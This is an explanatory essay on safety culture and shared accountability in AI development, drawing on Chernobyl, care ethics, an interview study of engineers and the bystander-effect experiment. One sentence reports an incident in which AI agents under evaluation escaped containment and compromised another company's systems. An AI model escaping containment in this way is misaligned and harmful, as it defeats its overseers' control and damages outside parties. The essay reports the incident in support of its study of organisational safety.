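# Organisational safety culture and shared accountability in developing and deploying AI

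## What safety culture means and where the idea comes from

Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that shapes how an organisation treats risk. It shows in whether an engineer investigates an odd test result, whether she reports it, and whether anyone acts on her report. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Airlines, hospitals and railways later adopted it, and researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these researchers argue that developers and teachers who value care, upkeep and joint ownership of a system find its dangers earlier. Judging that claim requires distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably.

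### Chernobyl and the advisory group

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the fourth unit of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, tested whether a turbine generator could power essential equipment as it spun down, until the backup diesels started. For the test, they held the reactor at a low, unstable power level with nearly all its control rods pulled out. The power surged and the reactor exploded. Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna, and the agency's expert panel, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), wrote up its conclusions in a week.

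The phrase first appears in that write-up, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG concluded from the operators' conduct that a plant should give one senior member of its operations staff complete authority and responsibility for safety, and should back its formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture". The report did not define the phrase, and it recommended combining safety culture with disciplinary measures. The idea was therefore introduced alongside a demand for one clearly answerable person, although people later invoke it in favour of sharing responsibility.

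By 1991 the phrase "safety culture" was widely used in nuclear writing, but the IAEA's director general conceded that its meaning "was left open to interpretation". INSAG responded with the IAEA report *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at a nuclear plant, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". This includes both the framework that managers build and how people respond to it. The framework consists of a stated policy, enough staff and money, clear duties, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. From individuals, INSAG wanted a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before a task, a worker should ask what can go wrong, what would follow, and what to do if a fault occurs.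 Following good procedures mechanically is not enough. INSAG expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long set of questions that governments, operators and designers could use to examine themselves.

A year later, INSAG corrected its account of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The Soviet account of 1986 had blamed the operators almost entirely. New evidence, much of it from two Soviet committees, led INSAG to put more weight on the reactor's design. Some supposed violations had broken no rule. In 1986, for instance, no rule forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power, although one should have. INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were ill judged, but it now found deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. A reader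 of the first report could have taken "safety culture" to mean only discipline in the control room, but that reading was hard to sustain after 1992.

The definition has two weaknesses that matter outside nuclear power. The first is that it describes only a good culture. The Confederation of British Industry preferred "the way we do things around here", one of several competing definitions collected in RSSB's *What is safety culture?*. This guide from Britain's rail safety body acknowledges that no universal definition exists. By the Confederation's definition, every organisation has a safety culture, though it may be a terrible one. The US National Academies similarly treat safety culture as, at its core, the priority an organisation gives to safety, visible in its assumptions and practices. This broader sense is more useful for AI because it prompts the question of what culture a company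 has, instead of whether it has one.

The other weakness is circularity. Investigators usually diagnose a bad culture after a disaster and then cite it as the cause. That explanation is useful only if an observer could have seen the problem beforehand. INSAG was at least partly aware of this. The 1991 IAEA report proposes signs that anyone can check while a plant is still running well, such as the backlog of work orders, how long safety systems stay out of service, and whether staff report errors that did no apparent harm.

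### The neighbouring terms

*Safety climate* is what workers say about safety priorities at a given time, and researchers usually measure it with a survey. The concept is older than safety culture, as *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* points out, and scholars still dispute how the two relate. The researcher Dov Zohar introduced safety climate as workers' shared overall perceptions of their workplace. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, he was challenging managers who blamed poor safety on their workers. For example, a survey asking nurses this month whether their manager would delay an operation over an incomplete checklist would measure their ward's climate. Whether the ward still delays operations for that reason after the manager has left is a matter of culture.

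*Psychological safety* concerns a different danger, the risk people take by speaking up. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a team's shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members believe they can admit errors and raise doubts without being punished or humiliated. For example, a junior developer can tell a full meeting that she mislabelled the test data and that last week's good result is void. Psychological safety does not make anyone look for hazards, so a relaxed and friendly team may have nothing to report because nobody has checked.

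A *just culture* protects people who make honest mistakes but still sanctions recklessness. A technician who deletes the wrong file and admits it within the hour gets help, while one who keeps switching off an alarm to finish early faces discipline. The 1991 IAEA report describes this approach without using the term. It treats errors mainly as experience to learn from, reserves discipline for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, and warns that sanctions must not teach people to hide their mistakes. The hard part is deciding whether a given act was an honest mistake or reckless. The safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker, whose advice Dobbe (2022) applies to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, wants organisations to settle the procedure for this in advance. He says they should keep it separate from performance reviews, allow appeals, and let people from across the organisation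 help choose who judges, since staff will not trust a process that management alone designed.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when a pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose on a label before the drug leaves the dispensary. Organisations can learn from near misses because they expose the same weaknesses as accidents, but they are easy to hide because no one was harmed.

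*Normalisation of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of an unsafe practice because it has not yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986. Suppose a software team ships a product with one failed safety test because the deadline is close, and no harm follows. The next release goes out with two failures, and within a year new recruits learn that the test is advisory. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take from Vaughan the point that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. They contrast her account with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers knowingly trade safety for profit. If Vaughan is right, dismissing such managers will not help much, because sincere and competent people also come to accept unsafe practices. Barkett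 and colleagues list four causes: pressure to produce, reassurance from past luck, organisational divisions that keep information from the people who could use it, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee.

### Who must act, who must answer, who must pay

An AI system used in American health care shows why responsibility, accountability and legal liability need separate words. The system picked out high-risk patients for extra care, and its developers used what each patient's care had cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model systematically underestimated Black patients' needs because, owing to structural inequalities, they spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions. The developers had worried explicitly about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was concealing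 it.

*Responsibility* is a duty to look after something or to bring about an outcome. In a hospital that uses such a model, the data team has a duty to check that the score tracks illness, and the ward doctors have a duty to notice when obviously sick patients score low. *Accountability* means being answerable to someone who can ask for an explanation and impose consequences. The medical director may have to explain to the hospital's board why patients were missed, and may lose her job over it, even though she never saw the code. *Legal liability* is an obligation that the law enforces. A court may order the hospital or the supplier to compensate a patient, and which of them pays depends on the contract and the jurisdiction.

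The three can fall on different people, and these mismatches cause harm. If nobody asks the data team about the score, the team has responsibility without accountability and is likely to neglect the check when work piles up. Conversely, Dobbe relays a warning that rules requiring human oversight of AI can leave front-line staff blamed for failures they have little or no control over. A lawsuit may compensate the patient years later without anyone inside the hospital learning which check to change.

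### How the idea reached AI

One route ran through system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people, rules and budgets. Its best-known figure is the engineer Nancy Leveson. Dobbe took seven lessons from her work and applied them to AI:

1. Reliable parts do not make a safe system. A predictive-policing model may satisfy a technical fairness measure while officers go on making more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police.
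2. Accidents grow out of the entire system, and a simple chain of causes and effects cannot describe them adequately.
3. Probabilities may be a poor way to understand risk. Training a model to make bad outputs rarer does not guarantee that it stays out of dangerous territory.
4. Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings, so change the surroundings.
5. Software can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause harm, because the serious flaws usually lie in the specification.
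6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. The drift is predictable enough for audits, investigations and reporting systems to catch.
7. Blame is the enemy of safety. Dobbe considers this lesson the most crucial, and it is where just culture comes in.

The fourth and seventh lessons were tested in March 2018, when an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. US government investigators identified her role as the probable cause, but they also listed poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of the drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. They attributed all of these to Uber's "inadequate safety culture", applying to an AI developer a term that came out of the Chernobyl accident.

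David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) examines safety culture in the AI industry. Manheim argues that audits and standards help people who care about safety but become box-ticking among people who don't. He is less sure that the industry can develop a culture of safety. Such cultures usually rest on agreement about the dangers, which people in AI lack. Nuclear and airline staff keep the risks in mind because they live with them, and checklists and drills suit these known, present hazards. Most AI risks, however, are rare, lie in the future or fall on strangers. The industry also inherited its habits from universities, where few researchers expect their work to be dangerous, and from start-ups that prize speed. Manheim recommends deliberate searches for future risks, red-teaming (paying people to attack a system before others do) and audits, though he expects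 audits to achieve little until companies put safety first.

Others are more hopeful about borrowing from other fields. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that auditors could assess AI developers' safety culture, and cites the IAEA's visits to nuclear sites as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such borrowings, finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are generally optimistic that AI can build on proven frameworks. Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that AI is not novel enough to need a new science of safety. They also reject discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI as a distraction, which lends some support to Manheim's point about disagreement. His point about remoteness now looks weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation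 escaped containment and compromised another company's systems.

### From a motive to a change

For a culture to prevent harm, a danger has to travel from the world into somebody's decision. The journey has six steps:

1. Someone has a motive to look, and the time.
2. That person notices the risk and recognises it as one.
3. They report it.
4. Someone with the authority to act hears the report and takes it seriously.
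5. The organisation acts.
6. The organisation learns, so that the remedy lasts and reaches others with the same problem.

The early steps went well in the case of the Chernobyl reactor's control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In this design, a length of graphite hung below each rod, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel and the reaction there briefly sped up, so an emergency stop could at first make things worse. Specialists identified the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief design engineer informed the other plants with reactors of this type and promised design changes. According to the IAEA report of 1992, he made none, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. People widely believed that the dangerous conditions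 would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions arose on the night of the test. INSAG judged the falling rods a probable decisive factor, though nobody knows what started the surge.

The risk reached the fourth step, at least on paper, and stopped at the fifth. The sixth step had failed earlier, since the operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of a 1975 accident at Leningrad in a reactor of the same type.

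Leveson's second lesson is a fair objection to presenting these steps as a simple sequence, because they affect one another. A worker who sees two reports get no response will probably not write a third, and may stop looking for problems. The sequence is still useful for sorting evidence. A survey in which staff say they feel free to speak bears on the third step, and a training course that makes developers more watchful bears on the first two. Even perfect results on both would not have changed the rods at Ignalina.

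## Care, maintenance and collective ownership as reasons to look for risks early

People have to look for dangers before they can report them, but those who build AI systems often have little reason to look, because launching a system earns much more praise than checking a year later whether it still works. In *Engineers on responsibility*, Drage, McInerney and Browne (2024) propose that companies treat responsibility for an AI system as everyday upkeep, which continues whether or not anything has gone wrong. They argue that people now tend to discuss responsibility only in a crisis, when they are looking for someone to blame. Their evidence comes from interviews at one large technology company, which they interpret using ideas from feminist philosophy.

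### From upkeep to early warning

The first of the argument's three steps is that an AI system still needs work after its release. A model learns from data gathered at a particular time and becomes less accurate as the world changes, which engineers call drift. Drage and colleagues point out that keeping a system working as intended takes constant recalibration and testing, and that somebody also has to know when to switch it off. Pendergrast and Pendergrast make a similar point about data in *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. A database that nobody updates shows the world only as it was on a certain date, which is a serious problem if a self-driving car uses it to steer.

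People who maintain a system stay in contact with it and so see its small failures. Pendergrast and Pendergrast think maintainers are "often best positioned to critically assess how things work" because they know the machines so closely. Someone who will still share responsibility for the system next year also has a reason to deal with a small failure now, unlike someone whose job ended at the launch. One team leader in the interviews wanted staff to "own the outcome and not own the task".

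Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag scans that show signs of a disease. The technician who recalibrates it each month notices that it marks nearly all scans from a new machine as clear. Although no alarm has gone off and no patient has complained, she investigates because she has worked with the model for two years and expects to be responsible for it next year. A contractor who delivered the model and moved on would not have seen this pattern.

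Pendergrast and Pendergrast illustrate the danger of neglect with California's 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. A faulty transmission line probably started it. Investigators found that the utility company, PG&E, had failed for many years to maintain and inspect its lines properly, including the tower where the fire began. The case supports the easier half of the argument, that skipping maintenance is dangerous. It does not show whether line workers who felt more responsible for the towers would have found the fault, or would still have lacked the budget to inspect them.

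### The ideas behind the argument

Care ethics is a school of moral philosophy that begins from people's dependence on one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, its followers usually regard care as a practice or a virtue more than as a theory. In *Defining Care*, an extract from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto (2008) gives a definition she worked out with Berenice Fisher, in which caring is everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. People can care for objects as well as for each other, so tuning a piano can be care, but creating a work of art or marketing a new product generally is not. By that standard, retesting last year's model counts as care, though much of what a technology company celebrates does not.

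Tronto divides care into four phases, which are easy to see in the hospital example:

- *Caring about* is the technician's recognition that some patients' scans need a second look.
- *Taking care of* means accepting responsibility for that need and arranging a response, such as finding the money and staff for a recheck.
- *Care-giving* is the hands-on work of rechecking.
- *Care-receiving* is the response of the people cared for, which Tronto considers the only way to know whether the care met their needs.

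She expects different people to handle different phases in practice. A nurse may notice something that the doctor misses, but the doctor decides on the treatment, and correcting the doctor is seldom part of the nurse's job. In bureaucracies, the people who decide how to meet a need often work far away from anyone who has it. This seriously qualifies the argument about upkeep, because contact with patients gives the nurse knowledge but not authority. A company could likewise employ attentive maintainers and still not act on anything they notice.

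Tronto also leaves most protection outside care, because protection is a response to someone presumed to intend harm, whereas care starts from another's need. Looking after a model attentively could plausibly catch drift, stale data and forgotten systems, but it is less obviously a defence against an attacker probing the model for weaknesses. A company also needs red-teaming, which is designed with an enemy in mind and is therefore closer to protection in her sense.

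If only the people receiving care can tell whether it has worked, a company needs to hear from them to judge its own maintenance. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theories of learning and design. It proposes a life cycle for AI systems that ends in "co-maintenance" and gives citizens a share in decisions at every stage, including a community veto. The proposal is based on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal, with twenty participants in total. One participant warned that monthly check-ins would last only if the budget paid for childcare and travel. The workshops produced a design for the process but did not test it, and fifteen of the twenty participants were researchers or industry practitioners.

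The University of Oxford project described in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* also uses care ethics, but applies it largely to AI systems themselves. It draws on Tronto for the principles of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, plus solidarity and symbiosis. Adjusting to users' feedback may well make a system better, but whether its engineers have any reason to check it is a separate question.

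Drage and colleagues take the word *response-ability* from Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. In a 2013 interview with Martha Kenney, Haraway described it as cultivating "the capacity to respond" and called it "irreducibly collective". She meant something people build together beforehand, rather than an answer they owe when someone demands one. For an engineering team, this might mean keeping the documentation current, learning how the system behaves when things go wrong, and agreeing whom to call. The idea is useful for thinking about preparation but less useful for resolving a dispute over who failed to prepare.

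The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) makes the case for sharing responsibility in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, starting with clothing sweatshops. The American retailer J. C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, through layers of importers, exporters and subcontractors. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is guilty of a crime, but the long hours and low pay also depend on retailers, governments and shoppers who mostly do what people around them consider normal.

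Young distinguishes two ways of assigning responsibility. Under a *liability model*, people assign responsibility for a finished event to the agents whose voluntary acts caused it, and by implication absolve everyone else. Her *social connection model* applies to ongoing harms. Everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular person. Applying this model also means questioning background conditions that people accept as normal. Young holds that people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. She would still keep liability, which she calls "indispensable" to law and morality.

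In a technology company, accepted practices might include releasing products quickly and promoting staff who launch new ones. If these practices lead to harm, sacking one engineer does not change them. Young's model does not fit a single firm perfectly, however, because she designed it for harms that nobody can trace. A firm can often trace them, since managers assign tasks and software records who changed what. Where missing records make tracing impossible, the firm can fix the problem by keeping them in future.

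Pendergrast and Pendergrast describe a firmer basis for joint ownership, the Māori idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under it, data remain tied to the people they came from, and someone must keep looking after them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, built language tools from data that volunteers helped to label. It governs them under its own guardianship licence, which is meant to keep the benefits with Māori. The licence gives the community a lasting stake in the tools, which an engineer lacks if the company can move them to another project next month.

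### Sixty-three interviews at one company

In 2020 and 2021, Drage and colleagues interviewed 63 employees of a multinational in the Global North, which they call TCX to protect its identity. The interviews took place online with recent graduates through to senior staff, in teams that included AI research, AI design, marketing, law and human resources. A contact inside the company helped find the first interviewees, and the researchers reached the rest by snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to others. The interviews covered AI ethics broadly, but for this paper the researchers analysed only the answers to one question, "who is responsible for AI?" They left "responsible" undefined to hear what workers took it to mean. They found 56 references to responsibility, in 27 of the interviews.

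The workers disagreed about who was responsible, and some did not know. Others thought everyone involved shares the responsibility, from the producers of the data to the people who maintain the finished model. Several split it by task, for instance between the team that runs a chatbot's infrastructure and the team that writes its logic. Many wanted a place where "the buck stops", but they disagreed about whether that should be the engineers, the product owner, whoever deploys the system, the chief technology officer or the chief executive. A few wanted both a shared sense of responsibility and a precise owner. The researchers describe such answers as conflicting, but they need not be, because a whole team can have a duty to look after a system while one person answers for it.

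Much of the trouble arose because staff and products kept changing. People left or changed teams, but the systems they had built remained. One interviewee described finding products that were "orphaned" because somebody had left and the company had no process for bringing in a successor. Another worker described software built thirty years ago that an organisation on the other side of the world was now starting to use, and did not know whether its makers or its new users were responsible for it.

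Interviewees wanted a "chain of custody" instead. It would let a data scientist see who was responsible for a model or dataset immediately before it reached her, and let its makers warn later users about how to use it safely. One interviewee said the chain broke at TCX because the company had no tight mechanism for keeping that information up to date.

Some people did not want to take responsibility for their part of the process. One interviewee knew many AI builders who thought responsibility belonged with the teams that maintain models. When a fault came back to the builders, "you're stuck doing debugging" instead of something more interesting. That remark is some of the study's best evidence for the low status of maintenance, because it shows an ordinary preference for other work rather than a major ethical failure. The team leader who wanted staff to own outcomes said ethics checklists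 could make matters worse, since people tick the box and consider their responsibility met.

The second theme is that maintenance is undervalued. One interviewee complained that monitoring a model mostly means watching performance figures, on the assumption that it will drift a little and need retraining, and called this "a very limited view of what might go wrong". Another blamed agile development, a way of working in short, fast cycles, saying that an engineer with someone standing over her concentrates on the task at hand and stops thinking about what the system might do to customers. Drage and colleagues conclude that the company neither asked its engineers to consider harms over time nor gave them a way to do so on the job. They connect this to a wider pattern in which women in the AI industry are more likely than men to clean and maintain datasets, and less likely to hold the prestigious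 jobs in machine learning.

The remaining theme concerns engineers who would have taken ownership but felt unable to. One was building a platform that other people could use for things the engineer strongly disagreed with. Interviewees worried that managers who choose new uses for a system may not understand it, and that an ethics committee would also lack first-hand knowledge. If these people make the decisions, engineers have less to take responsibility for. Fear of blame adds to the problem. One engineer said that engineers "are often scapegoated because they're doing the work".

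Drage and colleagues make four recommendations. Companies should cultivate response-ability by rewarding staff for paying attention to customers and context, and by giving them the means to act on what they see. They should raise the status of maintenance, perhaps by replacing individual ownership with collective stewardship. They should treat responsibility as continuing through ordinary times, which means slowing down enough to maintain old systems as well as build new ones. Finally, they should make it safe for people to own up to harm and put it right, which depends on psychological safety.

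### What a regular check is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much timing can matter. Suppose that each month the hospital's model processes scans from 1,000 patients who have the disease, and at first it misses 5% of them, or 50 patients. Drift then raises the miss rate by one percentage point each month, so the model misses 10 extra patients in the first month of drift, 20 in the second, and so on. After *n* months of drift, the extra misses total 10 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 5*n*(*n* + 1).

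A team that reviews the model every month and stops it when the miss rate reaches 8% will stop it after three months, when it has missed 60 extra patients. A team that reviews it once a year will stop it after it has missed 780. Waiting four times as long leads to thirteen times as many extra missed patients, because the number of extra misses rises each month. Delays in acting on a review matter for the same reason.

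| Arrangement (invented figures) | Months of drift before the model stops | Miss rate by then | Extra missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly review, alarm at 8% | 3 | 8% | 60 |
| Same, but results arrive two months late | 5 | 10% | 150 |
| Same, but managers take three months to act | 6 | 11% | 210 |
| Yearly review | 12 | 17% | 780 |

The calculation assumes that the hospital can count the patients its model misses, which is difficult. The hospital doesn't know that the model wrongly cleared a scan until the patient falls ill or somebody looks at the scan again. To estimate the miss rate each month, staff have to recheck a sample of cleared scans by hand, nearly all of which will have been cleared correctly. Interviewees at TCX preferred to avoid this sort of dull work.

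An average can also hide where the harm falls. Suppose that all the extra misses come from one clinic, which has the new machine and 100 of the 1,000 true cases. When the overall miss rate reaches 8%, the clinic's own rate has risen from 5% to 35%. A nurse there might have become suspicious in the first month, when the clinic's rate had tripled to 15% but the hospital's was only 6%. In a case like this, staff who work with the patients and machines can notice a problem before it is clear on a dashboard, but this helps only if someone listens to them.

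### Does caring make people find faults sooner?

That arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's values. An automatic test with an alarm at 8% would spare the same patients as a devoted engineer would. Tronto concedes something similar when she mentions a nursing-home worker who checks vital signs and thinks of it as just a job. She doesn't count this as care in the full sense, but the checks still get done. Even with an automatic test, somebody must set the threshold, defend the cost of the sample in a year when nothing goes wrong, and believe the alarm when it sounds. This is a reply to sceptics who might conclude that companies need only schedules, thresholds and budgets, and can ignore the philosophy. Values may matter mainly because they lead people to keep testing on schedule. That conjecture is reasonable, but the interviews do not test it.

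Drage and colleagues' evidence is testimony from workers at one firm. They did not examine fault records, compare teams that kept their systems with teams that handed them over, or measure how long any risk went unnoticed. They acknowledge that snowball sampling may have favoured people already well disposed to a project on gender, feminism and technology. Fourteen interviewees connected the absence of a responsible person with product ownership, so that concern was fairly widespread among those who discussed responsibility. However, the remarks about orphaned products, the chain of custody, downstream warnings and narrow monitoring all came from one person, Interviewee 51. The study is good evidence that orphaned systems existed at TCX and that some staff looked down on upkeep, but it cannot establish how common either was. It contains no evidence that lasting ownership helps people find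 risks earlier.

Other research does little to fill the gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers could run a direct test by planting known faults in comparable systems, leaving some systems with their original teams and handing others to new ones, and recording how long each fault survived. There are also indicators that are easier to collect. The IAEA's old suggestion of monitoring the backlog of work orders would apply easily to AI, as would counting the systems in use that have no named owner.

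Regular contact with a system may not always help people notice risks, because those who know it well are prone to normalisation of deviance, in which they come to accept worsening performance as normal. A technician who checks a model every month may barely notice its miss rate rising by one percentage point at a time, and by the time it has gone from 5% to 10% she may think the model has always missed a few cases. An outsider who compared this month's figure with last year's would be shocked. Caring for a system does not in itself prevent this, but a threshold fixed in advance and occasional reviews by outsiders help guard against it.

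Long attachment might also bias people in a system's favour. Pendergrast and Pendergrast discuss the related objection that maintenance preserves whatever already exists, including systems that discriminate. They answer that maintainers can change a system while keeping it running, and that good maintenance includes taking systems and data out of use. Interviewees at TCX agreed that maintenance includes switching things off. People who have looked after a model for years may still be slow to retire it, so a company might do well to give that decision to someone else. Shared ownership carries another risk, because each member of a group may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

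The age of the interviews also matters, because they predate the boom in generative AI. Deng and colleagues compare generative AI development to a supply chain, in which teams assemble products from models and datasets that other organisations made. A team can maintain its own part faithfully and have no contact with the part that is drifting. Drage and her co-authors accept that studying the culture of single firms is not enough, because AI systems rarely stay inside one firm.

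### Who ends up doing the work

Drage and colleagues themselves see a "significant risk" that engineers in a profit-seeking company will have no incentive to follow their recommendations. They quote the data scholar Catherine D'Ignazio, who describes the dominant model in companies as accountability to shareholders and profit. Later evidence supports their concern. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people mentioned that their companies often put responsible-AI work behind other development. There are a few exceptions, such as firms that consider careful documentation when judging some employees' performance, which is close to what Drage and her co-authors mean by giving maintenance more value.

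Their other worry is that the work of looking after AI systems will fall disproportionately on junior or disadvantaged staff. Tronto had long before used the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the way managers get other people to do the caring so that they have more time to manage, while those who merely pay for care feel no need to supervise it. Interviews in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) suggest that the burden is already unequal. Practitioners described exhaustion from pressing for fairness in organisations that measure output, and women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when colleagues expected them to speak for inclusion in otherwise uniform teams. If the people who care most about a system's failures are also the most tired and the least powerful, they will not keep giving early warnings for long.

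One response is to ask more of those with power. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which concerns the standard tests used to compare AI models, takes up the philosopher Maeve McKeown's revision of Young, in which powerful agents who can change an unjust structure are morally responsible for doing so. In a company, that means the executives who set deadlines, staffing and promotions. The technician can offer to recheck the cleared scans every month, but only her managers can give her the hours. Drage and colleagues want regulators to enforce existing rules on AI harms alongside any change in a firm's culture, rather than relying on executives to provide those hours voluntarily.

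## Sharing responsibility without leaving gaps

Five engineers who jointly own a model may all see the same odd result and each assume a colleague is dealing with it. Under collective ownership, the members of a group share responsibility for a system beyond their own tasks. Whether this catches more risks depends largely on how the group divides the work.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the "problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He later applied the idea to companies. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) finds two obvious responses inadequate. Punishing individuals may penalise people who could not have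 prevented the harm. Holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, regardless of what each did.

The familiar excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" makes matters worse. It is often true in a large organisation, because people are replaceable, but if it excuses one person it excuses all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson rejects the excuse and recommends describing the harm more precisely. No single person may be responsible for the environmental damage from an oil spill, but one person may well be responsible for failing to take the usual precautions during drilling.

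Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers. In a *responsibility void*, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is *fragmented*, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose a hospital's model misses patients because one team trained it on scans from old machines and a manager ignored a nurse's complaint. Responsibility is then fragmented, and good records would let an investigator work out who was responsible for what. If every team did careful work and the fault arose only from the way the parts interacted, there is a responsibility void. Better records of each team's work would not have prevented that fault, so somebody needs the job of monitoring the system as a whole.

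The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and software firms' practice of owning products while disclaiming liability for them. She found many hands at four levels. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, adds the long process of building a machine-learning model. One group may define the task and choose the data, another may train many versions and pick the best, and a third may monitor that version in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow when the second group selects a version.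 Statistical error also gives developers a new excuse. If everyone expects a diagnostic model to miss 5% of cases, its developers can describe any missed patient as part of that 5%.

These difficulties arise after the harm, when people want an explanation, but the problem of many hands also affects what people do beforehand. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that people in such organisations who bear some responsibility are less likely to recognise it. If everyone is responsible, he warns, "no one is likely to do anything about it".

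### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested something close to this. They put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom, with only one microphone live at a time. The experimenter told them he would not be listening. Every other voice each student heard was a recording. One of the recorded speakers, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave her room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor, stopping after six minutes. They mainly varied how many other people she believed could hear the seizure.

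| Other bystanders she believed were listening | Students tested | Share who reported before the fit ended | Chance that at least one member of such a group would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one person helps. If each of *n* people independently helps with probability *p*, the chance that none of them helps is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For five bystanders, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, so the extra bystanders added almost no protection. If each of the five had been as likely to help as a student who thought she was alone, the chance would have been over 99.99%.

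The close match between the three figures is partly luck. If one more of the 13 students in the largest groups had reported, the 84% would have been 91%, and with one fewer it would have been 73%. The gap between lone bystanders and groups also closed with time. Darley and Latané made the same calculation for different moments and found that 45 seconds into the fit, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having helped, while a group of five had none. By the end of the six minutes, all the students who thought they were alone had reported, as had 62% of those who believed four others were listening. At that rate, at least one person in a group of five would almost certainly have helped by then. The larger group therefore mainly delayed help, and a hospital with a drifting model faces the same kind of delay.

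The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students' scores on a questionnaire about social responsibility did not predict how fast they reported the emergency, but the number of bystanders they believed were present did. With about 65 students, the study could have missed a modest effect of personality. Still, the result is some evidence against relying on caring values alone to produce early warnings.

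Unlike a seizure, a slow risk in a company usually gives ambiguous signs, and there may be months in which to act. Speaking up can damage a career, while the students only had to walk down a corridor. Colleagues can also talk to each other, which Darley and Latané thought might counteract the effect. It might equally make things worse, if five calm colleagues persuade one another that nothing is wrong. Their decisions to stay silent are then not independent, so the formula overstates the protection. In the extreme case, where all five rely on the same reassuring dashboard, they provide no more protection than one person. The experiment gives companies good reason to expect the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem will be in an office. It also didn't test the main thing a company can do about it, which is to give someone the job of responding.

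### One owner, and a duty on everyone to report

The simplest remedy is to give one named person the duty to act and everyone else the duty to tell that person about problems. Darley and Latané point out that intervening directly in an emergency may take skill or strength, but anybody can report one. A junior data labeller who cannot repair a model can still tell its owner that the labels look wrong.

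Assigning the work also gets more from the same effort. Suppose five engineers each check a system on one working day in five. If they choose their days independently, nobody checks on about 33% of days (0.8^5), whereas with a rota somebody checks every day.

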